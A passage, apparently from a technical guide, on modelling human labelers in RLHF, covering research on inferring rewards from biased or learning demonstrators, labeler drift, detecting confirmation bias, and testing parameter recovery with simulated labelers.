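A list also covers only the biases that somebody has thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, instead trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn any biases in the data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. Its score was the true reward that an agent would earn by acting optimally on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

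Shah and colleagues first assumed that people are close to optimal. They trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. The average score was 86%, but it fell to 3% when they skipped the training on optimal behavior.

The version that scored 3% still predicted behavior better. When the walls on the map moved, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that assumed near-optimality. Its planner and rewards fit the behavior together, but the rewards were useless on their own, so an auditor who looked only at predictive accuracy would have chosen the wrong version.

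The other approach was to learn the biases from tasks whose goals are known. The network learned how a demonstrator plans from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used this to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. It scored 90%, compared with 80% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect optimality.

These gains were smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, while the two learning methods scored 87% to 89%. The exact algorithm made no allowance for bias, but it also beat both methods on all five demonstrators that were biased but not noisy. It scored only 9% on a demonstrator that was noisy but otherwise optimal. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce the loss from approximate planning, and networks have improved greatly since 2019.

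*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the idea of known goals. It proposes training a model to predict rewards directly from behavior, without modeling the planner, using tasks whose rewards people know or can label.

In RLHF, a known-goal task could be a comparison with a stated criterion. Suppose an auditor tells labelers to judge only correctness and shows them two correct answers, one a unit longer than the other. In the earlier example, ordinary comparisons showed only that the length weight and length bias summed to 0.5, with a β of 2. If labelers now choose the longer answer 69% of the time, the log-odds are 0.8. Dividing by β gives a length bias of 0.4, which leaves a length weight of 0.1.

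This works only if labelers have the same bias in both kinds of task, and Shah and colleagues call their version of that assumption strong. People may be more careful when they know there is a right answer. If labelers chose the longer correct answer only 55% of the time, the auditor would estimate a bias of 0.1 and wrongly treat the other 0.4 as something labelers value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modeling imperfect people assume that people's behavior doesn't change over time, which may not hold for labelers who learn on the job.

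### How wrong the assumption can be

An auditor also needs to know how much damage a slightly wrong assumption can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan illustrate the worst case with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A single parameter, also between 0 and 1, describes the person's preferences, and a higher parameter favors higher numbers. The developer's model of the person is correct except that it misses how the person behaves when the parameter is almost 0, which is to wildly overrate numbers in a tiny interval around 1. When this person picks 1, the developer infers a parameter near 1, although the true one is near 0. The interval can be so narrow that the model is almost perfect by any average measure.

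That bias is aimed at exactly the action the developer happened to observe, which real biases are unlikely to be. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the log-probability of each action curve downward as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The model error is the average KL divergence between what the person would do and what the model predicts. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Because the reward error is squared, the model error must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the reward error. If c is close to zero, the limit is too loose to be useful.

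This result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the data would identify the reward if the model were right. An auditor also can't measure the model error by checking how well the model fits, because the formula compares the model with the person at the person's true values, which nobody knows. Suppose the true length weight is 0.1 and the bias is 0.4. At the true weight, a model that omits the bias would predict that labelers choose the longer of two equally accurate replies 55% of the time, but they actually choose it 73% of the time. Fitting raises the model's length weight to 0.5, which makes the prediction exactly right and hides the mistake.

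Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with a lunar-landing game. They recorded 10 people, many of whom misjudged gravity and crashed too early, and trained a policy to imitate their combined play. They then inferred the landing pad's position using models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This is encouraging, but the position of a landing pad is one number, and preferences about text are much harder to infer.

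Assuming the wrong noise level can be a mild mistake. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a constant, which leaves the ranking intact. But it can change the ranking when a developer combines several kinds of feedback. If written demonstrations are noisier than comparisons, for example, giving both the same β makes the demonstrations count for too much. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) notes that earlier work often set β to 1 implicitly, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback.

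Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can give a worse result than ignoring their behavior and keeping the initial probabilities for each possible reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with various biases on 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, and measuring how much probability the inference gave to the true one. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby without considering a larger one farther away. A model that leaves out short-sightedness would conclude that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

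Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noise alone. Even using the wrong formula for short-sightedness helped.

When the inference used the correct model of the bias, biased people often revealed more about their values than rational ones did. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued, and the inference typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%. A developer needs an accurate model of the bias to benefit from this.

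These findings seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planner did well while ignoring several biases. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. On Shah's maps, a method could score well by finding the best square even if it got the other rewards wrong, while Chan and colleagues penalized any uncertainty about the reward function. An auditor should therefore check how a wrong assumption affects both the scores and the decisions a developer will make with them.

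Developers can also be wrong about which options a person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In their simulations on four maps, the typical mistake about a person's options caused no loss, and some types of mistake were provably harmless on average. The worst type occasionally caused losses about ten times as large as the biggest losses from similar types, and in the extreme case the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Something similar could happen in RLHF if labelers read only the opening of a long response and the developer assumes they judged the whole response.

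### What the auditor should record

The auditor should write down each normative assumption before fitting the model, with the reason for accepting it and the conclusion that depends on it. For a project concerned about length, the record might include these:

| Normative assumption | Possible justification | What could change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers usually choose the response they prefer | They understand the task and have no reason to answer backward | The whole ranking could be reversed |
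| Most of the liking for length is a bias | Labelers who have time to reflect say the shorter reply would have served them better | Longer replies could rank above slightly more accurate ones |
| Considered statements count for more than quick choices | Labelers make them with more time and information | Different choices would count as errors |
| On tasks with a stated criterion, labelers are trying to meet it | The auditor explains the criterion and pays for correct answers | Bias estimates from those tasks would no longer be valid |

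Factual assumptions belong in a separate list, because the auditor can test them. Reading times can suggest whether labelers read both responses in full. The auditor can also compare several kinds of task with known answers to see whether a length bias is the same across them, though this doesn't show whether the bias is the same on tasks without known answers.

To see what depends on an assumption, the auditor can refit the model with a plausible alternative and compare the rankings. In the length example, treating the whole liking for length as a value changes the winner when the longer reply is 0.3 less accurate, but not when it is 0.7 less accurate. If reasonable people disagree about the assumption, the auditor can report both rankings and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the system's goals.

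## Modeling labelers who learn while they work

The labeler models so far give each person fixed values, biases and noise. But a labeler may judge differently in the tenth week of a project than in the first, because reviewers have corrected them, they are tired, or they have changed their mind about what makes a good answer. To allow for this, an auditor needs a model of how the change happens. Psychologists have a well-studied model for one kind of change, learning from outcomes.

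### How a learner updates and chooses

The model gives each option an estimate, Q, of how well it turns out. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves toward the outcome, r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the surprise, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a labeler chooses between detailed and brief answers, and a reviewer then approves the choice (r = 1) or rejects it (r = 0). If α is 0.3 and the labeler's Q for detailed answers starts at 0.5, an approval raises it to 0.65, and a rejection then lowers it to about 0.46.

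The learner then chooses by the softmax rule, which for two options looks like the Bradley–Terry formula with the changing Q values in place of fixed scores:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

*The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, a study of human learning, uses both equations and calls β "value sensitivity". If β is 5 and the value of brief answers stays at 0.5, the labeler would choose the detailed answer 68% of the time after the approval and 44% of the time after the rejection.

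Two additions cover common departures from this pattern, and *Modulation of value-based decision making behavior*, a study of rats, gives equations for both. One is a learning bias, a systematic distortion in how someone updates their beliefs. The model represents it with separate learning rates, α⁺ for outcomes better than expected and α⁻ for outcomes worse than expected. If reviewers approve an option with probability p, its Q settles on average where the upward and downward moves balance:

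average Q = pα⁺ / [pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻]

With α⁺ = 0.4 and α⁻ = 0.1, the labeler's estimate settles at 0.8 for an option that reviewers approve half the time and at about 0.94 for one that they approve 80% of the time. The labeler overrates both options, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.14.

The other addition is perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcome:

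log-odds of A over B = β[Q(A) − Q(B)] + π[φ(A) − φ(B)]

Here φ is 1 for the option chosen last time and 0 for the other. If the two Q values are equal and π is 1, the labeler repeats the last choice 73% of the time. A negative π makes the labeler tend to alternate. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* also fits a version in which the tendency builds up over several choices. Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones and repeating choices out of habit both make people stay with an option, and psychologists dispute how much each contributes to human behavior.

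### When the learning model applies

The update requires an outcome, and much labeling doesn't provide one. Someone who marks a preference and moves on to the next pair never finds out whether the choice was good. The learning model applies only where labelers receive corrections, approval scores or calibration tasks with known answers, or where they use a model repeatedly and see how its answers work out. For example, the method in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) reveals the correct answers to practice tasks soon after workers complete them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks to counter drift, so developers who use them may also be teaching the labelers.

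What Q measures depends on where the outcomes come from. If r is a reviewer's approval, Q is the labeler's estimate of what reviewers approve, which may differ from what the labeler values. For example, a labeler who likes brief answers may learn to choose detailed ones because reviewers approve them. That is fine if the developer wants labelers to apply a written policy, but not if they want to learn the labelers' own preferences. When people use a model for their own work, r is closer to their own satisfaction, but the developer often can't observe r.

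Labels can also change without any feedback, and then the auditor needs other models:

| What changes | Effect on the labels | Change to the labeler model |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler tires | Choices move toward 50–50 on all pairs | Let β fall during a session |
| The labeler's standards shift | Choices change on pairs that differ in the affected quality | Let that quality's weight vary over time |
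| The previous item affects the next judgment | Each label depends partly on the one before | Add a term for the previous item or label |
| The labeler learns from outcomes | Choices follow the feedback that person received | Update Q after each outcome |

An auditor can't let β and all the weights vary freely over time, because halving β has the same effect on choices as halving every weight. A tired labeler's choices therefore can't be distinguished from those of a labeler who has come to care half as much about everything. This is the scale problem discussed earlier, except that the scale can now change over time.

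### How much labelers drift

Most measurements of drift come from tasks such as classifying tweets or images, not from comparing AI responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note a similar gap for psychological strain, where most of the evidence comes from content moderation and safety labeling.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fall in agreement. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Agreement across the whole dataset was 0.76, which is "excellent" by convention but does not reflect the decline.

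Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.5 labels in training to up to 1.9 in the last two batches. This means that a label differed from the one before it about two-thirds of the time in training, but as little as about half the time in those batches. Perseveration would lengthen runs, but so would a batch with more tweets of one kind.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Working speed and tweet length made little difference. This seems to suggest that standards shift from day to day, but the later batches were also the most spread out, and some coincided with end-of-term deadlines, so timing, fatigue and outside pressure all changed together.

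*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect in a much larger group. It analyzed judgments from 908 people, who each labeled a batch of 50 tweets. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet in a batch "hate speech" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it "offensive". Fatigue or boredom could explain this, but everyone who labeled a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so the data can't show the cause.

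When labelers see items in the same order, averaging their labels also doesn't remove short-term effects. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a label depends on the previous one after controlling for the correct answer. When people judged which of two events came first, they tended to alternate. Among reasonably accurate workers, an item with a 50% chance of getting one answer after the opposite answer had only a 36% chance of getting it after the same answer. When people rated translations, they instead scored a translation higher if it followed a good one. For the more reliable workers, this effect shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item task, so practice seems to have helped.

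In the translation data, the score gap between items that followed good translations and items that followed bad ones was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per item. With 15 workers per item, the gap was still 0.12, because all of them had seen the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the shared bias into noise that averages out. This is easy to do, and RLHF developers could do it too.

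People also differ in how they change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, identified nine people in an image-labeling dataset who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two halves of their sessions. These nine were chosen for their declines, so they don't show what is typical. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) reports that workers' accuracy on a real labeling platform varied over time, and concludes that a single ability score per worker is inadequate. The change can be sudden. In a drift check for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, one of two labelers called 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another batch labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a model of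 gradual fatigue would not fit.

Mou and colleagues handle drift with a neural network that uses a record of whether a person's recent answers were correct to determine when to rely on that person. Preference labels usually have no correct answer to check against, so an RLHF developer could build such a record only with calibration tasks.

### Treating a learner as fixed

Inference that ignores learning can reveal almost nothing about an agent's preferences, according to simulations in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020). The simulated agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares, each worth 0 to 4 points. The 25 possible reward functions each started with a probability of 4%. The agent learned from experience, using an extension of the Q update to tasks with many steps. After 181 routes, an inference method that assumed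 the agent wasn't learning gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%.

The early routes were the most misleading. If a fixed agent stays away from a square, it presumably doesn't want what is there, but a learner may not have found it yet. As the learner's behavior stabilized, its routes became easier to interpret. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practice before data collection starts. An RLHF developer could similarly set aside each labeler's first labels.

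The opposite mistake, treating a fixed agent as a learner, was about as harmful, so an auditor shouldn't assume learning by default. Getting the details of the learning wrong did less harm. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how much the agent relies on rewards it has received versus its earlier estimates. When the true value was 0.5, the inference gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

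When the model of how a person learns is right, a learner can reveal more about their preferences than someone who already knows the task. In one example, a person chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. Suppose the fruit is random whichever action they choose. Someone who knows this has no reason to favor either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. A learner who gets an apple becomes more likely to repeat the action if they like apples and less likely if they don't.

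In another test, Giles and Chan used four reward functions that differed only by the shifts between steps described earlier, so a fixed agent would behave identically under all four. The learner's changing behavior was enough to identify the true one. On the grid, however, the fixed agent was more informative than the learner when choices had little noise.

These were small simulated problems, and the inference method was given both the learning rule and what the agent had experienced. To get the same benefit with real labelers, an auditor needs at least a record of the feedback each one saw.

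### What a learner's choices reveal on their own

Without that record, the auditor has only the choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can infer from choices under two assumptions about the learner.

The weaker assumption is vanishing regret. Regret is the total reward the learner misses by not always choosing the best option, and it is called vanishing if its average per choice falls toward zero. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret after T choices is at most √T, a learner misses at most 100 points over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice.

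If an observer always guesses that this learner's latest choice is the best option, the total loss from following those guesses is at most 1 point more than the learner's own regret. The observer can therefore find the best option, or one nearly as good, without modeling how the learner learns.

However, an observer can't always learn how strong the preferences are. Suppose a labeler always chooses the most concise answer. This labeler has no regret if conciseness is all that matters, or if every answer is equally good. No method can use the choices to distinguish these cases, so in the worst case the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks, however long the observer watches. This matters when the favorite option isn't available, or when the developer has to weigh conciseness against accuracy.

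The stronger assumption is that the learner's estimates approach the true rewards and that the learner chooses by the softmax rule with a known β. As with the noisy choices described earlier, how often the learner picks each option then determines the gaps between their rewards. If β is 1 and a labeler settles on choosing A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, A's reward exceeds B's by log(60/30), or about 0.7, and B's exceeds C's by log(30/10), or about 1.1.

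Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can apply this calculation to each option's share of all choices so far, including early mistakes. As the learner improves, mistakes make up a smaller part of the record, and the average error in the estimated rewards falls toward zero. The guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely chooses some option, because the observer then has little evidence about it. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, related guarantees without this weakness.

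A known β and an exact softmax rule are strong assumptions about real labelers. Both also require the learner to end up close to the truth, which a learner with a lasting bias may never do.

### How a biased learner can look unbiased

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can detect such a bias. They simulate a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. The person uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs, choosing the option with the highest draw, and updating those beliefs after seeing the outcome. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

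In the simplest version, the bias is a fixed distortion of what the person perceives. A good outcome looks good with probability u, and a bad one looks good with probability v. An option with a true success rate μ therefore seems to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a person sees good outcomes as good 80% of the time and bad outcomes as good 20% of the time. To this person, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and one that succeeds half the time seems to succeed at a rate of 0.5. An unbiased person with the same starting beliefs, whose options really succeed at rates of 0.74 and 0.5, is just as likely as the first to perceive a success after any given choice. The two people therefore update in the same way and choose with the same probabilities at every step, however long the observer watches.

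The bias still matters for decisions. Suppose the developer has a third option and has measured its success rate directly as 0.8. The first option is better, with a true rate of 0.9, but an observer who assumes the person is unbiased will estimate its rate at 0.74 and pick the third. If u is smaller than v, the person's ranking also reverses. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, options with true rates of 0.9 and 0.5 seem to succeed at rates of 0.35 and 0.55, so the person comes to prefer the worse one.

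Biechy and colleagues checked the proof by simulating 10,000 people of each type, with up to 800 choices each. Logistic regression, a more flexible machine learning classifier and the best possible statistical rule each identified who was biased with 50% accuracy, give or take 0.3 points. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 48.8% and 50.7% on a smaller set. The theorem guarantees this result, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but adds no evidence about people.

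The problem disappears if the observer also knows the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who knew them became nearly certain who was biased. A developer who sends labelers corrections or approval scores already knows these outcomes and only has to keep a record of them. But the developer doesn't know the outcome when it is a labeler's private experience of using a model.

### Exposing confirmation bias with forced failures

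Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which the distortion depends on what the person already believes. The person always notices successes, but the more they trust an option, the more often they mistake its failures for successes. At one setting, someone who expects an option to succeed half the time notices a quarter of its failures, and someone who expects it to succeed 90% of the time notices only 1%.

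This can keep people choosing a worse option. In one simulation, the person started out optimistic about an option that succeeded 50% of the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. In 46% of the runs, the person got stuck on the worse option. After 1,000 choices, biased people had missed 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones.

The observer can remedy this by intervening so that an option the person trusts repeatedly fails, then watching what the person does next. An unbiased person learns that the option no longer works and stops choosing it, while a person with confirmation bias mistakes most of the failures for successes and keeps choosing it.

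Biechy and colleagues wanted the observer to classify 95% of people correctly, given equal numbers of each type. They proved that 260 forced failures in a row would be enough. In simulation, 16 were enough if the observer could also make the person keep choosing the option. If the person chose freely and the observer made the option fail only when the person picked it, the test took 27 rounds. This version put unbiased people through about 10 forced failures instead of 16, because they soon moved on to other options.

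These numbers are for an extreme bias. At the start of the test, the simulated person expected the option to succeed 83% of the time and, by the formula, noticed about 3 in 10,000 failures. Both versions still worked when the person noticed 8% of failures at the start. At 11%, the gentler version did not reach the target within 600 rounds, while the forced version reached it in 24.

None of this used human data, so nobody knows where people would fall on that scale. The only measured distortion came from Qwen3-4B playing the user, and it was much weaker. Even when confident, the model reported failures as successes at most 35% of the time. The gentler test would probably miss a bias of that size.

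Forced failures can also fail to reveal a fixed distortion. If a person sometimes overlooks good outcomes but never mistakes a bad one for a good one (v = 0), a forced failure looks the same to them as to an unbiased person, so an observer cannot tell the two apart with any schedule of forced failures. If v is above 0, as in the example with 80% and 20%, the biased person will take some forced failures for successes, which gives the observer something to detect. Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how much the observer could learn from this. They also leave open which interventions would identify this kind of distortion, and whether someone who only watches choices could ever identify confirmation bias.

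Biechy and colleagues don't recommend running the test on real users as it stands. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people and might drive them away, and someone who abandons an option may be annoyed or suspicious rather than persuaded. They say that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited". They call for consent, low stakes, counter-evidence that participants can verify, and safeguards for cases where a person who sticks to a belief is right.

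An auditor could stay within these limits by using real corrections. Consenting labelers could answer factual questions that many people confidently get wrong, see the correct answers with sources, and later answer similar questions. If confident labelers changed their answers less than unsure ones after equally clear corrections, that would be consistent with confirmation bias. Well-founded confidence could have the same effect, though. Nobody has shown that such a test would work, or that a bias on factual questions carries over to preferences.

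To fit any of these models, the auditor needs to know who gave each label, when, in what order and after what feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the RLHF datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the labelers, and usually leave out breaks, workload and what each labeler had already seen. The developer has to start recording this information before labeling begins, because most of it cannot be reconstructed afterward.

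## Testing parameter recovery with simulated labelers

After writing down the labeler model and its assumptions, the auditor can use parameter recovery to test whether the planned data and fitting code would give the right answer if the model were true. Algebra can show what unlimited labels would determine, but the auditor will have only a few thousand labels on particular questions, and code that may contain bugs. To run the test, the auditor chooses parameter values for simulated labelers, generates their labels, fits the model to those labels and compares the estimates with the chosen values.

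### Running the test

The auditor first draws parameters for each simulated labeler, such as a β, an accuracy weight and a length weight. The range of values matters because a model can recover some well and others badly. Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range to fits of real data or to earlier studies or, if neither exists, simulating as wide a range as possible. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* (Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis, 2023) tested models of how people trade money against delay, and gave each simulated person all the parameters fitted to one real participant. This preserves realistic combinations, such as impatient people who also choose erratically.

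An unrealistic simulation can make the test too easy. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes that most of its simulated hard-drive datasets contained more failures, and therefore more information, than the real one. Simulating labelers who are more consistent than real people would make the test too easy in the same way.

Next, the auditor simulates labels for the questions that real labelers will see, with the same number of labels per person. For each pair, the computer draws a label at random using the model's probability. If the labelers learn from corrections, the simulation has to include the corrections.

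The auditor then fits these simulated labels by running every stage of the code that will fit the real ones, with the same starting values, penalties and stopping rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred how far ahead people plan when crossing a simulated road. For its recovery test, the study generated as many episodes as each participant had played. It recovered how participants ranked on one measure, the shift in planning depth near a vehicle, with a correlation of 0.90. But the test refitted only the final stage of the method and kept the earlier stages fixed, so it did not check those stages.

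Their recovery test also changed how another result could be interpreted. Participants whose inferred planning depth varied less tended to report more anxiety. The test showed that this correlation could arise from differences in how often people planned at each depth overall, even if people didn't differ in how they adjusted their depth to the situation. An auditor should therefore test recovery of the quantity a conclusion depends on, as well as the model's raw parameters.

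### Comparing estimates with the truth

The most useful output is a plot of estimated against true values for each parameter. If recovery were perfect, every point would lie on the diagonal. Unlike a single summary number, the plot can show that recovery works for small values but fails for large ones.

Researchers have no standard way to summarize the plot. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026), which describes software for simulating consumer choices, lists 36 versions of the recovery error alone, some of which cancel the arbitrary scale of the scores and some of which do not. For labelers, a short list covers the main problems:

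| Measure | Calculation | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Mean of estimate minus truth | Estimates that are too high or too low overall |
| Root mean squared error | Square root of the mean squared error | Large errors that cancel in the average |
| Coverage | Share of uncertainty intervals that contain the truth | Overconfident or overcautious intervals |
| Interval width | Upper limit minus lower limit, averaged | Data that say little about the parameter |
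| Correlation between estimates | Correlation across labelers whose true values were uncorrelated | Parameters that trade off against each other |

*Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026) reports squared error, coverage and width together, which is sensible because very wide intervals can achieve perfect coverage. In the hard-drive study, 274 of 288 intervals (95.1%) contained the true value, almost exactly the share expected of 95% intervals. With only 100 independent intervals, the measured coverage of correct 95% intervals can easily fall anywhere from 91% to 99%, so the auditor needs several hundred simulations to detect a modest problem.

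Many studies report the correlation between true and estimated values. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), for example, used Pearson correlations to check recovery. A high correlation means that the estimates rise roughly in a straight line with the true values, but the estimates can still be wrong. Suppose a procedure returns half the true length weight plus 0.3. True weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, and the correlation is 1. If a developer assumes that labelers with a weight above 0.3 want long answers, all three labelers will be put in that group, although only one belongs there.

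The correlation also depends on how varied the simulated labelers are. If random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is about 0.95 when the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only about 0.45 when the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.05. An auditor could therefore raise the correlation by simulating more extreme labelers. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of how travelers learn which routes to take, reports average bias and a normalized error for each parameter alongside the correlation.

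When recovery fails, the auditor can use the known true values to find the cause. A maximum-likelihood fit should make the simulated labels at least as probable under the estimates as under the true values. If it doesn't, the code has stopped too early or at a local peak. Wilson and Collins suggest running the fit from many starting points and checking that the best result stops improving. If the fit is good but the estimates are still wrong, the auditor can simulate four times as many labels, which should cut random error by about half. An error that stays the same suggests a bug or parameters that no amount of this kind of data can identify.

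### Why near-certain choices say little about noise

Wilson and Collins ran 1,000 simulations of a learner who chose 1,000 times between two slot machines. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each simulated learner had its own learning rate and β. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values overall, but the β estimates were accurate only when the true β was between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning-rate estimates were worse too.

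Choices carry little information about β when they are almost random or almost certain. If a learner's estimates match the true payout rates, the gap between the machines is 0.6. A learner with a β of 1 then chooses the better machine 65% of the time, and one with a β of 10 chooses it 99.8% of the time. With a β of 20, the learner would make only about six mistakes in a million choices, so 1,000 choices are hardly enough to distinguish a β of 20 from a β of 30.

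The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. If a labeler compares similar pairs n times and picks the better response with probability p, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is approximately

1 / √[n × p × (1 − p)]

With 100 comparisons, this gives:

| Probability of choosing the better response | True log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
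| 88% | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 0.47 |
| 98% | 3.9 | 0.71 |

At a choice rate of 98%, the estimate depends on about two unexpected choices, so one more or one fewer would change it a lot. 13% of the time there would be no unexpected choices, and the best-fitting log-odds would be infinite. Reducing the standard error to 0.20 at this choice rate would take about 1,280 comparisons.

Near-ties have the smallest standard error, but they are poor evidence about β because that error is still large relative to the true log-odds. If two responses have a known score gap of 1 and β is 0.2, the true log-odds are 0.2, the same size as the standard error, so the estimate of β could easily be 0 or 0.4. Pairs with moderate gaps are the most useful, and which gaps count as moderate depends on the labeler. The range from 1 to 10 in the slot-machine example depends on the payouts and the number of choices,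 so it is not a general rule.

### How an omitted bias distorts the other estimates

Wilson and Collins simulated players who favored the left slot machine, as if a fixed bonus had been added to its value. They found that leaving such a bias out of the fitted model can distort the estimates of both β and the learning rate.

The parallel in RLHF would be a labeler who favors whichever response appears first. Suppose β is 2, response A is better than B by 1, and appearing first is worth 0.5. With A first, the log-odds of picking A are 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3, so the labeler picks A 95% of the time. With B first, they are 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, so the labeler picks A 73% of the time.

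If the developer shows each order equally often but leaves position out of the model, the two rates average to 84%. That corresponds to log-odds of 1.67, so the fitted β would be 1.67 instead of 2, even if the true gap were known. The model would treat part of a consistent habit as randomness. If A always appears first, perhaps because the software lists the newer model's response first, the error would distort the estimated values. With β known to be 2, A would seem better than B by 1.5.

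Position bias is easier to fix than length bias because the developer controls the order in which responses appear. The developer can separate the effect of position from the quality of the responses by showing the same pairs in both orders, recording the order, and including it in the model. Swapping the order doesn't separate length from quality, because each response keeps the same length.

### The tradeoff between length weight and length bias

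In the earlier example, labelers valued accuracy and length but also had a bias toward length that they would not endorse. Ordinary comparisons determined only the sum of the length weight and the length bias. A recovery test that reports only the correlation can miss this problem.

Suppose the auditor simulates labelers with a length weight and a length bias that each vary independently and evenly between 0 and 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are enough comparisons to determine β and the sum exactly. The fitting code starts both parameters at zero and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction makes the labels more probable. Because the weight and the bias have exactly the same effect on the choices, the code always changes them by the same amount, so each ends up at half the sum:

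| True length weight | True length bias | Estimated weight | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The code has no information about how to divide the sum between weight and bias. Even so, across many such labelers, the average error is zero and the correlation between true and estimated weights is 0.71, which could be mistaken for moderate success. The correlation arises because a labeler with a high weight also tends to have a high sum. The problem is visible in the correlation between the estimated weight and the estimated bias, which is 1 although the true values were unrelated.

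Refitting one labeler from different starting points also shows when the data determine only the sum of the weight and the bias. If the true sum is 0.5, starting at a weight of 0.4 and a bias of 0 leads to estimates of 0.45 and 0.05, while the opposite start leads to 0.05 and 0.45. On a plot with the weight on one axis and the bias on the other, the estimates from all starting points fall on a straight line. Modelers call this line a ridge because the fit is equally good everywhere along it and worse on either side.

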